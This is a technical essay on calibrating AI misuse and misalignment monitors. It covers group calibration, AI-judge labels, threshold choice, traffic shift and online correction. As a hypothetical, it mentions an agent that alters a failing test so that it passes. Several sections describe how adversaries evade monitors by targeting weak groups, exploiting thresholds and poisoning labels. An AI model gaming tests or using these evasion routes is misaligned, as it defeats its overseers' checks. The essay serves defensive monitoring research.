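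But the method needs an estimate of the overall misuse rate, π, and if that estimate is twice the true value, every group's estimated rate doubles too. The confirmed cases also have to be representative. Suppose they all come from the monitor's own flags, and the monitor catches 90% of misuse in other languages but only 50% in Korean. The Korean share of confirmed cases falls from 20% to 12%, so the estimated Korean misuse rate falls to 0.12%. The monitor's average score of 0.1% then looks nearly right, but only because the estimate undercounts the Korean misuse that the monitor missed.

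In experiments on census, credit, mortgage and medical data, the estimates mostly agreed well with those from complete labels. On a collection of online comments, corrections based on weak labels also improved calibration within groups, even for a classifier trained on complete labels. The researchers created the weak labels by hiding information from fully labeled datasets, which ensured that the confirmed cases were representative. An operator's collection of past abuse reports and red-team attacks would probably be much less representative.

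### AI judges

A language model can label far more conversations than people can. Pinterest uses one to label its samples, and each label costs about 95% less than human review. In internal tests, the model's accuracy was within about 3% of human reviewers', but overall accuracy is not very informative when violations are rare.

If a judge catches a share r of true cases and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, the rate it measures is

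measured rate = r · p + f · (1 − p)

where p is the true rate. Suppose p is 0.1%, r is 90% and f is just 0.1%. The measured rate is then 0.19%, almost twice the true rate, and more than half of the judge's positives are wrong. An operator who knows r and f can solve the equation for p. But estimating an f of 0.1% with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points takes about 100,000 harmless conversations labeled by people, as many as measuring p directly.

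Having people check only the judge's positives takes much less work. Among 100,000 conversations, the judge would flag about 90 true cases and 100 harmless ones, so people would read only about 190. This removes the false positives but not the misses. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a study of statistical analyses that use AI-made labels, finds that false positives usually cause most of the bias when true cases are rare and the errors are random. When 3% of cases are true, misses cause half the bias only if they outnumber false positives by about 33 to 1. But misses can matter much more if the judge tends to miss a particular kind of case, and people can find this out only by reading some of the records it didn't flag.

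Labeling errors that differ between groups are a serious problem for multicalibration. Suppose the true misuse rate is 0.1% in both English and Korean, and the judge catches 90% of misuse in each language but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless English conversations and 0.5% of harmless Korean ones. The measured misuse rates would be 0.19% in English and 0.59% in Korean. A monitor with perfect scores would appear to score Korean conversations far too low, and correcting it to match the judge would make those scores almost six times too high. Conversely, if the monitor and the judge are similar language models that make the same mistakes in Korean, an audit based on the judge's labels will miss them.

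A medical study illustrates how much the labels used for checking can matter. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) trained breast-density classifiers on mammograms after adding label errors to one subgroup. When that was the largest subgroup, the detection rate there fell only slightly if the classifier's threshold was set using clean labels, but fell to 52% if it was set using labels with the same errors. Detection also fell by about 10 percentage points in two smaller subgroups whose labels were correct.

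Dobi and colleagues recommend estimating a judge's error rates on a random part of the sample it labels, rather than on a convenient test set. For multicalibration, an operator would have to do this separately for each important group. Error rates measured in English may not apply to Korean, for example, so reviewers who read Korean could check all of the judge's Korean positives and a random selection of its Korean negatives.

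### Deciding what counts as misalignment

Even unlimited labels wouldn't help if reviewers disagree about what they are labeling. This is a particular problem for monitors that look for intentional misalignment, in which an AI system does something it knows is against its developer's rules. Reviewers can't directly see what a system knows from a record of its actions.

Suppose an agent has to fix a program and changes a failing test so that it passes. If the agent's written reasoning mentions that the user won't notice, most reviewers would call this intentional. If the record contains no such reasoning, the agent might have believed that the test was out of date. An agent that cheated deliberately and one that made a mistake could leave identical records, so reviewers could not determine the correct label from the record, however carefully they read it.

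The meaning of a score depends on who labels the data. If 10% of agent tasks are clearly misaligned and another 20% are ambiguous, a strict team might report a misalignment rate of 30% and a lenient one 10%. A monitor calibrated to one team's labels would be badly miscalibrated for the other's. If the strict team labels coding tasks and the lenient one labels research tasks, an auditor will find a difference between the two kinds of task even if the agents behave equally well in both.

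Keeping only the cases on which reviewers agree excludes ambiguous cases and changes the base rate. Red-teaming creates more ambiguous cases, because a red team trying to get misaligned behavior past a monitor will start by removing any reasoning that reveals intent. What remains may be impossible to label with confidence.

Developers can avoid some of this by labeling what the agent did instead of why. Reviewers can usually establish whether an agent copied private data to an outside server or turned off logging. When testing its Claude Code monitor, Anthropic similarly counted cases in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted, which doesn't require judging the agent's intent. A monitor trained on such labels estimates the chance of a harmful or unauthorized action, including honest mistakes, so its scores don't measure the probability that the agent is deliberately working against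 its users.

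## Thresholds and error rates across groups

An operator has to choose a threshold even when the labels are trustworthy and the scores match them in every listed group. Multicalibration lets the operator use one threshold for all the groups, but it doesn't make their error rates equal.

### One threshold for every group

The earlier rule sets the threshold by comparing the harm of a missed case with the harm of a false flag. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) shows that if scores are calibrated, no other fixed threshold has lower expected harm. If scores are multicalibrated, the same is true inside every listed group, so the operator can apply one threshold without looking up which groups a conversation belongs to. Flagging everything or nothing would then not lower the expected harm in any listed group.

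An operator who uses a single threshold does not need scores that are calibrated at every level. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) studies decision calibration, which for one threshold requires only that the average score be correct among the flagged inputs and among the unflagged ones. The harm from flagging a set of inputs depends on how many true cases it contains, and the average score predicts that number correctly. Kiyani and colleagues prove that, under this condition, acting on the scores as if they were fully calibrated is the best rule in the worst case. To apply this result to each group, an operator would check two averages per group instead of every score level, but would have to repeat the check after changing the threshold.

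A shared threshold doesn't make flags equally reliable in every group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, points out that the mix of scores above the threshold can differ between groups. If scores are calibrated and the threshold is 0.5, flags are right 60% of the time in a group whose flagged inputs all score 0.6, and 95% of the time in a group where they all score 0.95.

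### Why the error rates differ

As in the earlier example with English and Korean, calibrated scores can still lead to different error rates in two languages. Suppose a first monitor escalates 2,000 Spanish and 2,000 French conversations to a second monitor, which scores each conversation either 0.1 or 0.9. The scores are calibrated in both languages, but 20% of the Spanish conversations and 50% of the French ones are misuse. The operator considers a miss and a false flag equally harmful, so the threshold is 0.5.

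| | Scored 0.9 | Misuse among these | Scored 0.1 | Misuse among these | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 250 | 225 | 1,750 | 175 | 1.6% | 44% |
| French | 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 10% |

Nine in ten flags are correct in both French and Spanish. But the monitor is more than six times as likely to flag a harmless conversation in French as in Spanish, and more than four times as likely to miss misuse in Spanish as in French.

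Chouldechova gives a formula that connects these numbers:

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) · (1 − precision)/precision · (1 − miss rate)

Here p is the group's base rate and precision is the share of flags that are right. For Spanish, the false-positive rate is 0.25 × 0.111 × 0.5625, or 1.6%. Two groups with the same precision but different base rates can't have both the same false-positive rate and the same miss rate, unless the flags are always right or the monitor catches nothing. If the false-positive rate and the miss rate were each 10% in both languages, 90% of French flags would be right but only 69% of Spanish ones.

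Chouldechova was responding to a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. Defenders of the tool replied that its scores were calibrated for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so any threshold that made the ratings equally reliable for both groups had to produce some difference in error rates.

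Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result without a threshold. They ask for calibration within each group, the same average score for true cases in every group, and the same average score for harmless cases in every group. Let a be a group's average score for true cases and b its average for harmless ones. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

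p · a + (1 − p) · b = p

In the example, a is 0.55 and b is 0.11 for Spanish, while a is 0.82 and b is 0.18 for French. The equation can hold for two groups with different base rates but the same a and b only if a is 1 and b is 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

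When misuse is rare in every group, base rates are always close in absolute terms, so false-positive rates can differ by a tiny amount but a large ratio. Suppose a monitor catches half of all misuse in each language, and half of its flags in each are correct. Its false-positive rate is about 0.005% in a language where 1 conversation in 10,000 is misuse, and about 0.05% where 1 in 1,000 is.

Calibration is slightly easier to reconcile with equal error rates at a single threshold than with equal average scores. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, show when calibrated scores can give equal error rates at a shared threshold, and present a method that eliminated the error gap for COMPAS while keeping the scores calibrated. This is possible because calibration, unlike equal precision, allows a larger share of flags to be correct in one group than in another.

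In the example, an operator could equalize the error rates and keep the scores calibrated by blurring the scores. The operator would give a score of 0.69 to all the Spanish conversations that scored 0.9 and a random 88 of those that scored 0.1, and a score of 0.31 to all the French conversations that scored 0.1 and a random 351 of those that scored 0.9. The scores would still be calibrated in both languages, and each language would have a false-positive rate of 6.5% and a miss rate of 42%. But total errors would rise from 400 to about 750. Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, similarly find that equalizing even one kind of error while keeping scores calibrated is no better than randomizing some of an existing classifier's predictions.

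### Is the gap unfair?

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that unequal error rates are at most evidence of unfairness, and that calibration within groups is the only statistical criterion that might be necessary for fairness. His example is an algorithm that predicts coin flips for people in two rooms and is as good as any predictor could be. Suppose half the coins in the first room land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10%, while in the second room the figures are 60% and 40%. Predicting heads for every coin above 50% gives a false-positive rate of 10% in the first room and 40% in the second, even though half of all flips in each room are heads. It is hard to see how this algorithm treats anyone unfairly.

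*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that error rates depend on how risk is distributed within each group. A threshold that holds everyone to the same standard therefore usually produces different error rates across groups, and the difference alone can't show whether anyone discriminated.

Equalizing false-positive rates can also hurt people without helping anyone in the group with more false flags. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues against equal false-positive rates as a measure of fairness. To raise the Spanish rate to the French rate of 10%, the operator would have to flag 150 randomly chosen Spanish conversations that scored 0.1. This would catch 15 more cases of misuse but wrongly flag 135 more conversations, and French users would be no better off. Lowering the French rate to the Spanish rate of 1.6% would mean not flagging most of the French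 conversations that scored 0.9, which would raise the French miss rate to 86%.

On the other side, Kleinberg and colleagues observe that harmless people in the higher-scoring group "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". A harmless user writing in French is more likely to be blocked partly because of what other people do in French. Hellman (2020) takes a middle position in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, arguing that a different ratio of false positives to misses in two groups is a reason to suspect unfairness but is not itself unfair. The example supports this caution, because the operator weighed the two errors equally in both languages, yet Spanish has one false flag for every seven misses and French has one for every miss.

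The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a more demanding view from the philosophers Lazar and Stone. They consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developer could improve it for that group without unreasonably compromising predictions for others. This is probably the most useful test for monitors because it focuses on something a developer can change. In the example, the monitor's AUROC is 0.90 in French but only 0.77 in Spanish, so the high Spanish miss rate is partly due to a weaker ability to recognize misuse and partly due to a lower base rate. If more Spanish training data would improve that ability, having calibrated scores is not a good reason to leave the monitor as it is.

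However, more training on the same features may not help. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) proves that a score violates equal error rates more as it gets closer to the best score possible with the available features. To narrow the gap without making decisions worse, a developer would need features that reveal more about Spanish conversations.

An error can also do more harm to one group than to another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Long argues that thresholds should then differ too. For example, wrongly blocking a question might harm a nurse more than a hobbyist, which would justify a higher threshold for nurses if the monitor could identify them. A difference in false-positive rates matters much less if a flag only leads to a quick human review than if it leads to a ban.

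*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) challenges the claim that group-calibrated scores mean the same thing for everyone. A person belongs to many groups, and a score that is calibrated for French speakers may be miscalibrated for French-speaking chemists. Hu notes that only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group. Multicalibration excludes groups that depend on the true label, but the objection still applies to observable groups missing from the list. An operator can therefore promise that a threshold means the same thing across the listed groups, but not for every individual user.

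### A separate threshold for each group

Some operators may prefer to promise an error rate, such as missing at most 5% of misuse in any language. Conformal risk control is a way to choose thresholds with such a guarantee, and Aldirawi and Guo (2026), in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*, study versions that work group by group. Applied to a monitor's misses, the method for one language is as follows:

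1. Collect n confirmed cases of misuse in that language.
2. Lower the threshold until (misses + 1)/(n + 1) is at most the target rate α.
3. If no threshold achieves this, flag everything in that language.

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next case of misuse as a miss. If that case is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all n + 1 cases, the chance of missing it is at most α. This guarantee is exact for any sample size, and the scores don't have to be calibrated. The same method can control false positives by using harmless conversations and raising the threshold.

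The method flags everything unless a group has at least 1/α − 1 labeled cases, which is 19 for a 5% limit and 99 for a 1% limit. At that minimum, the threshold must catch every labeled case. Aldirawi and Guo prove that deterministic methods other than theirs can face the same problem if they use only the group's own data and have to work for any distribution. Pooling data from several groups could avoid the problem, but would require assumptions about how the groups are related.

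This makes false positives much easier to control than misses. An operator can guarantee a false-positive rate of 0.1% with 999 harmless conversations, which are easy to find. In a language where 1 conversation in 10,000 is misuse, finding 19 cases of misuse would take labeling about 190,000 random conversations. Confirmed cases from past investigations are easier to get, but the guarantee then depends on future misuse resembling them.

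The guarantee also holds only on average over the samples an operator might have drawn. With 19 cases and a 5% target, the true miss rate will exceed 10% in about one sample in seven. Limiting one kind of error can also make the other very large. To miss only 10% of the Spanish misuse in the example, the operator would have to flag so many conversations scoring 0.1 that the false-positive rate would rise from 1.6% to 78%.

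Overlapping groups create another difficulty. A Korean chemistry conversation belongs to two groups, which may have different thresholds. Splitting m such groups into as many as 2ᵐ separate cells would leave very little data in each. Aldirawi and Guo offer two alternatives, which in monitoring terms work as follows:

- Set a threshold for each original group, and give every conversation the lowest threshold of any group it belongs to.
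- Use one threshold for all conversations, low enough for the most demanding group.

Both approaches keep the miss rate below the target in every group, but in some groups they flag more cases than is needed to meet that target. With a single threshold, one group with too few labels can cause the system to flag everything.

Aldirawi and Guo tested these approaches on predictors that return a set of possible answers. Larger sets are more likely to include the right answer but are less useful, like a monitor that flags more. In a simulation with 100 labeled cases and a target error rate of 10%, a threshold that ignored groups had an error rate of 12.1% in a rare group. Separate group thresholds lowered this to 6.2%. Splitting the groups into eight cells lowered it to 0.5%, but only by returning an average of 6.3 of the eight possible answers, compared with 4.6 for the group thresholds.

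They also graded eye disease in 2,428 retinal images on a five-level scale. A shared threshold produced sets about 8% larger than group thresholds did, because the severe cases determined it for all groups. With less data for setting thresholds, the severe group had too few cases in 98% of trials, and the shared threshold returned nearly all five grades for every image. But in another simulation, the shared threshold produced sets that were 17% smaller, so neither approach is always better.

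### When the reference prompts are unlike real ones

A threshold chosen for a target false-positive rate achieves that rate only on the kind of prompts used to set it. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested this on detectors that identify jailbreaks from a language model's internal signals. They set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts from a curated collection of instructions, then applied it to harmless prompts from real users.

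The table shows results for a detector called MTK on four language models. The researchers also reset the threshold using real-user prompts and measured how many attacks from twelve families the detector still caught.

| Model | False positives, curated threshold | False positives, reset threshold | Attacks caught after reset | Least-caught family | AUROC for that family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
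| Llama-2 | 23.6% | 5.4% | 57% | 3.4% | 0.90 |
| Llama-3 | 11.6% | 3.2% | 74% | 0.2% | 0.92 |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 4.8% | 61% | 10.8% | 0.93 |
| Vicuna | 25.2% | 4.2% | 55% | 2.6% | 0.85 |

With only 200 prompts, chance could have raised the false-positive rate to about 9%, but not to 12% or 27%. A threshold based on 200 real-user prompts did better, so the kind of prompt mattered more than the number. Four other detectors mostly had the same problem. An operator who set the threshold on curated prompts would block far more legitimate users than planned.

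The detector's high catch rate had depended partly on flagging a quarter of harmless real prompts. Resetting the threshold fixed this but let more attacks through. On Llama-2, the average share caught fell from 97% to 57%. The detector missed nearly all attacks from some families, even though it usually ranked them above harmless prompts. One family's scores on Llama-2 were bunched just below the threshold, so lowering it enough to raise the false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% increased the share caught from 11% to 100%.

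Separate thresholds for each attack family can't solve this problem, because an operator doesn't know an attack's family until after recognizing it. Another approach is to change the examples that MTK uses for comparison. Adding examples that resembled one poorly detected family raised that family's detection rate on Llama-3 from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of that family, and the average for the others fell from 47% to about 10%.

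These results support setting thresholds on real traffic and reporting the share of attacks caught in each attack family. They may overstate detection, since the researchers used published attacks that nobody had adapted to the detectors. At a stricter false-positive target of 1%, no internal detector caught more than 42% of attacks on average.

### Thresholds for scores known to be wrong

An operator who knows which way scores are miscalibrated for a group, but doesn't have corrected scores yet, can move the threshold for that group. Suppose the operator has weighed false flags against missed misuse and set the threshold at 0.20, but Korean conversations that score 0.12 are misuse 20% of the time. If higher scores still mean higher risk, a threshold of 0.12 for Korean gives the right decisions.

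Rothblum and Yona consider a harder case, in which the operator knows only that the true rate at any score is within α of the score. They look for the threshold with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning the extra harm compared with the best threshold in hindsight. If t is the usual cost-based threshold and lies between α and 1 − α, the answer is to keep it, because the score is as likely to mislead in one direction as the other in the worst case. Below α, the answer changes:

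- If t is between α/2 and α, use 2t − α.
- If t is below α/2, flag everything.

When the threshold t is near zero, the conservative threshold is lower than t because a true rate can't be below zero. Suppose t is 0.05, the bound α on calibration error is 0.06, and a conversation scores 0.045. The true rate could be anywhere from 0 to 0.105. Flagging the conversation could be wrong by up to 0.050, and not flagging it could be wrong by up to 0.055, so flagging is slightly safer. The two possible errors are equal at a score of 0.04, which is therefore the conservative threshold. For thresholds near 1, the adjustment goes the other way, toward flagging less. The adjustment is larger still if the operator knows only the average size of the error (the ECE).

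In one test, Rothblum and Yona predicted deaths among patients with brain injuries, using a model that had no data on which patients had suffered from low oxygen. The model was poorly calibrated for those patients, and at some thresholds, using it was worse than treating everyone or no one. A conservative threshold based on an α of 0.2 effectively removed this harm. But when they trained models on more data, assuming a large α made decisions much worse, because these models had smaller errors.

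For rare misuse, even a small calibration error can make the adjustment extreme. If a miss is about a thousand times as harmful as a false flag, the usual threshold is about 0.001, and a possible calibration error of 0.002 means flagging every conversation under the rule. An operator who can't review every conversation would have to measure the error near the threshold more precisely, separately for each group where it might differ.

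## Changing traffic and adversaries

Operators fit corrections and thresholds to labels from past traffic, then apply them to new traffic. The mildest kind of change is covariate shift, where the inputs change but the probability of misuse given an input stays the same. Multiaccuracy limits the damage from many such shifts, but it protects much less against adversaries, who can choose which inputs to send and may be able to corrupt the labels.

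### Predicting errors on new traffic

Suppose security conversations rise from 50% to 90% of traffic in the chemistry and computer security example. If the misuse rate within each topic stays the same, the overall rate rises from 30% to 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.50 = 46%. The monitor still gives every conversation a score of 0.30, so its scores are 16 percentage points too low on average.

The operator could have predicted this error from the old data. Let w(x) be the density ratio, which is how many times more common input x is in the new traffic than in the old. Here w is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for security and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for chemistry. Counting each old conversation w(x) times reproduces the new traffic, so

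E_new[s(x) − y] = E_old[w(x) · (s(x) − y)]

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.20 − 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.20 = −0.16. The equation holds only if the old traffic included every kind of input found in the new traffic.

The right-hand side is the quantity that multiaccuracy limits, with w in place of a group. If a monitor is multiaccurate with tolerance α for a class of functions that includes w, its average error on the new traffic is at most α. A similar bound holds if w is a weighted sum of functions in the class. In the example, w is 1.8 times the security group plus 0.2 times the chemistry group, so a monitor that is multiaccurate for both topics has an average error of at most 2α after the shift. A monitor with corrected scores of 0.10 and 0.50 would predict the new rate of 46% exactly, without any new labels.

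If the class contains only an approximation h of the density ratio, the limit becomes

|E_new[s(x) − y]| ≤ α + E_old|w(x) − h(x)|

because s(x) − y is always between −1 and 1.

*Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern et al., 2022) introduced this use of multiaccuracy. The usual alternative, propensity scoring, estimates w from unlabeled samples of the old and new populations and uses it to reweight the labeled data. Analysts have to repeat this for every new population, but they can build a multiaccurate predictor once, before they know what the new population will be.

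When the traffic mix changes, multiaccuracy keeps only the average score accurate. In the earlier example of agent tasks and chat conversations, the monitor was multiaccurate for both groups and calibrated overall. If agent tasks rise from half of the traffic to 90%, the average score and the average rate both stay at 0.5. But the true rate at a score of 0.8 falls to 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.64, so an operator who blocks everything above 0.7 would be wrong in 36% of blocks instead of 20%. Multicalibration for the two groups would have prevented this.

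Guaranteeing that scores stay accurate within a group after a shift also requires a stronger condition. Ye and Li prove that scores stay multiaccurate after a shift if they were accurate for every product of a group and a density ratio. For example, if security conversations become more common, scores for Korean conversations are guaranteed to stay accurate on average only if they were already accurate for Korean security conversations, not just for Korean conversations and security conversations separately.

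### Tests under shift

Kim, Kern and colleagues tested their approach on two American health surveys with different mixes of people. They trained a random forest on the first survey to predict who would die within 15 years, corrected it with an auditor based on ridge regression, and used the corrected model to estimate death rates in the second. The table shows the errors in percentage points.

| | First survey's rate | Propensity scoring | Random forest | Random forest, corrected |
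|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10.1 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Ages 18 to 24 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| Hispanic | 8.2 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Ages 75 and over | 4.2 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2.2 |

The correction reduced the random forest's error in 11 of 12 demographic groups. The exception was people aged 75 and over.

How well the correction works depends on whether the auditor can represent the shift. In a second test, the researchers created increasingly extreme artificial shifts and predicted whether people had voted. A correction based on decision trees had low error when a decision tree had also generated the shift, but considerable error when a logistic model had. Ridge regression had low overall error.

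Ye and Li's simulations favored trees instead. The simulations shifted the data toward regions defined by products and squares of two features, such as inputs for which both features were unusually large. Auditors that added a constant or a linear correction helped little, while tree-based auditors reduced the average bias and the squared error much more. Ye and Li suggest matching the auditor to the expected shifts, and using a flexible one such as trees if little is known about them. The voting results show that trees aren't always safer.

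Neither study tested monitors, and real changes in traffic can be messier than the ones they examined. For instance, when Fedorova and colleagues applied corrections from one question benchmark to another, some made the scores worse than leaving them uncorrected. Operators often know about some changes in advance, such as a launch in a new country or a new coding product, and can add the affected groups and their combinations before the traffic arrives.

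### When an adversary chooses the shift

Ordinary changes in traffic usually affect many kinds of input, but an adversary can send only inputs from the group where the monitor is weakest. If that group makes up a share μ of the old traffic, the density ratio of the adversary's traffic to the old traffic is 1/μ inside the group and zero outside it. Multiaccuracy with tolerance α then guarantees only that the average error on the adversary's traffic is at most α/μ.

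| Group's share of traffic | Largest possible error if α = 0.01 | α needed to limit the error to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.025 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| 1% | 1.00 | 0.0005 |
| 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.00005 |

If each group's error is weighted by its share of traffic, a tolerance of 0.01 guarantees nothing for a group with 1% of the traffic, because no error can exceed 1. An operator can set a separate limit for each small group that matters and label extra conversations from it. But an adversary needs to exploit only one group, and there will always be smaller groups without their own limits.

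Averages over known attacks can hide the same problem. The detector in *Beyond AUROC* that missed nearly all attacks from some families would do little to stop an adversary who found one of those families.

A monitor can be perfectly calibrated within a group and still catch little of that group's misuse, as in the example with Spanish and French conversations. Multicalibration doesn't stop an adversary from choosing the language with the higher miss rate.

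### What group guarantees leave out

An adversary may find a group that nobody listed, such as English chemistry conversations in the earlier grid of languages and topics, and the guarantee would not apply to that group. Searching for groups automatically helps only if the auditor has the relevant features. In Ye and Li's simulations, even flexible tree-based auditors barely reduced group bias when they had no data on group membership.

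Users also control many of the features that define groups, such as language, formatting and what they say about themselves. Suppose 10,000 conversations a month share such a feature, 10 of them are misuse, and the monitor correctly gives all 10,000 a score of 0.001. If adversaries then add 90 misuse conversations with the same feature, the misuse rate rises to about 1%, ten times the score, even though the harmless conversations haven't changed.

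This can still count as covariate shift if x is the full text of a conversation, because adversaries' texts may differ from everyone else's. But the density ratio is then high for exactly the texts that adversaries send. A class of functions that included this ratio would already have to separate misuse from harmless use, which is the monitor's task.

Operators can rely more on features that users cannot easily change, such as which product a request came from. They could also use features that users control only to raise scores. This would stop adversaries from joining a group to get a lower score, but it would leave scores too high for harmless members of groups with little misuse.

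The probability that a given input is misuse can also change. A piece of software might be harmless today but become a common part of attacks next month, making the same request for help with it more likely to be misuse. The covariate-shift equation then no longer holds, and accuracy in every group on old traffic does not guarantee accuracy on new traffic.

In *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) extend multicalibration to changes in how labels relate to inputs by letting the weighting functions depend on both. They prove that if the class of weighting functions includes the density ratio for each setting where the predictor will run, no adjustment based on the score alone can improve the predictor much in any of those settings. In practice, a developer would need labeled data from several settings, such as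 different months or products, and would have to hope that future changes resemble the differences among them.

A useful score that meets this condition may not exist. Wu and colleagues point out that if one of the weighting functions is the label itself, only a perfect predictor meets it. "All attacks" was not an admissible group for the same reason. Their method did better than existing methods at predicting poverty, income and power use, but they did not test it on misuse.

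### Detecting a shift without labels

Some researchers use the monitor's own behavior to detect shifts, since labels are expensive. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, use a safety classifier's internal representations to estimate how likely each decision is to conflict with the operator's policy. These estimates can reveal a shift without labels. The operator then updates the estimator with a limited number of new labels, and retrains the classifier only if this update fails. In the best case, the method caught 81% of the unsafe content the original classifier had missed.

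Such estimates can also become unreliable after a shift. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested models that estimate whether a guard model's decision is correct. On 13 held-out datasets, even the best pairing of estimator and guard model had an average ECE of 0.206.

Confidence scores may also fail to reveal a drop in accuracy. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), which proposes an alarm for unfamiliar inputs, cites a case in which small changes in a classifier's embeddings ruined its accuracy while its confidence stayed high. For an activation probe, the developer may cause the shift. *D²-Monitor* (2026) notes that developers fit a probe once, in a single setting, while the model it monitors and the safety policy may both change. The same paper describes calibration under distribution shift as a long-standing open problem.

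An alarm that monitors only inputs cannot detect a change in their meaning if they look the same as before. Detecting such a change requires new labels.

### Poisoned labels

An adversary may also try to corrupt the labels, for example by filing false abuse reports that the operator later uses for training. In ordinary training, bad labels for one group can change the scores of another. *Multigroup Robustness* (Hu, Peale and Shen, 2024) illustrates this with a learner that can only classify everything as harmless or everything as misuse, and picks whichever matches more labels. If 501 examples are labeled harmless and 499 are labeled misuse, changing two harmless labels to misuse reverses every prediction.

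They call a training method multigroup robust if the damage to each group depends only on the corruption within that group. Let s be the scores after training on n clean examples, and s′ the scores after training on corrupted ones. For every group g, the method must satisfy

|E[g(x) · (s(x) − s′(x))]| ≤ (L + M)/n + ε

where L is the change in the number of true-case labels in the group, M is the number of inputs that the adversary added to or removed from the group, and ε is a small allowance.

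Multiaccuracy provides this protection because it keeps each group's average score close to the average of that group's own labels. Suppose an operator has 100,000 labels, 10,000 of them for Korean conversations. If an adversary changes 500 of the Korean labels from harmless to misuse, the average Korean score can rise by about 0.05. If the adversary instead changes 5,000 labels in other languages, the average Korean label does not change, so the average Korean score can move only within the allowance.

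Every round of the correction has to use the whole training set, including any poisoned labels. If a developer instead corrects a finished monitor with separate data, the guarantee covers corruption of that data but not of the original training data.

Hu and colleagues also prove that, given enough data, any multigroup robust method that gets the overall average right on clean data must be approximately multiaccurate. The condition about the average excludes useless methods, such as one that ignores its data and always produces the same scores.

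In experiments on census data, researchers trained models to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 and changed some of the labels for white men. This made a logistic regression model less accurate on average for white women and for black men and women, although their labels were unchanged. After the correction, the errors for these groups stayed small and accuracy was about the same. The correction also worked against an attempt to harm predictions for white women by adding only data about white men.

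With 100 groups, the theoretical guarantee requires more than 100 million labels to reduce the total allowance to 0.05, though the correction worked with far fewer in the experiments. Dividing the allowance by a group's share of the data makes it larger for small groups, as with covariate shift.

Multigroup robustness also does not protect the group whose labels an adversary corrupts. Someone who plans to misuse a model in one language would have a reason to corrupt labels in that language, and if it has few labels, a few false ones could be enough. An operator could limit this risk by checking a random sample of user reports in each group before training on them.

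### Updating scores as traffic arrives

An operator can also keep correcting the scores as labels come in. Lee, Noarov and colleagues (2022), in *Online Minimax Multiobjective Optimization*, present an algorithm for online multicalibration that works even if an adversary chooses every input and every label. For each new input, the algorithm does the following:

1. Look up the running total of errors (outcome minus score) for every combination of group and score level.
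2. Give the combinations with the largest totals exponentially more weight.
3. Choose a score, at random if necessary, so that the expected weighted error is close to zero or negative whatever the label turns out to be.
4. Observe the label and update the totals.

The random choice keeps the adversary from knowing the exact score in advance. An adversary who knew it could make every input that scored below 0.5 a true case and every other input harmless, so that each score was wrong by at least 0.5.

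Let α be the largest error for any combination of group and score level, after dividing by the total number of rounds T. With |G| groups and n score levels, its expected value satisfies

E[α] ≤ 1/(rn) + 4√(ln(2|G|n)/T)

where r is the number of possible scores within each level. A large r makes the first term negligible. For 100 groups, ten score levels and 100,000 labeled rounds, the second term is 4√(ln(2,000)/100,000), or about 0.035.

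The guarantee doesn't assume that future traffic resembles past traffic, so it covers changes in meaning and groups that users can join at will, as long as those groups are on the list. The bound averages over all rounds, so an error of 0.035 would allow the monitor to score 3,500 true cases in one group as zero. Limiting the error to 0.05 within a combination that occurs in 1% of rounds would take nearly 500 million labeled rounds. If 1 conversation in 10,000 is misuse, a monitor that scores every conversation zero has an error of at most 0.0001, far below the bound.

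The algorithm needs a label for every round, but an operator may label only a thousand of its million daily conversations. At that rate, collecting 100,000 labels would take 100 days. If the operator chooses those conversations at random, the guarantee also provides some information about the unlabeled ones, but if reviewers see only flagged conversations, successful attacks with low scores are never counted.

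Late labels weaken the protection further, because the algorithm can't correct an error until the labels that reveal it arrive. If that takes two weeks, an adversary can exploit a weakness for that long and then move to another group. Poisoned labels would also distort the scores, because the algorithm treats its labels as correct.

On its own, the algorithm does not use an existing monitor's scores. Lee and colleagues show how to include them by treating each of the monitor's score levels as an additional group. With enough rounds, the new scores are then guaranteed to be nearly as accurate as the monitor's would be after perfect recalibration. But with ten score levels, 100,000 rounds are far too few for this guarantee to be informative.

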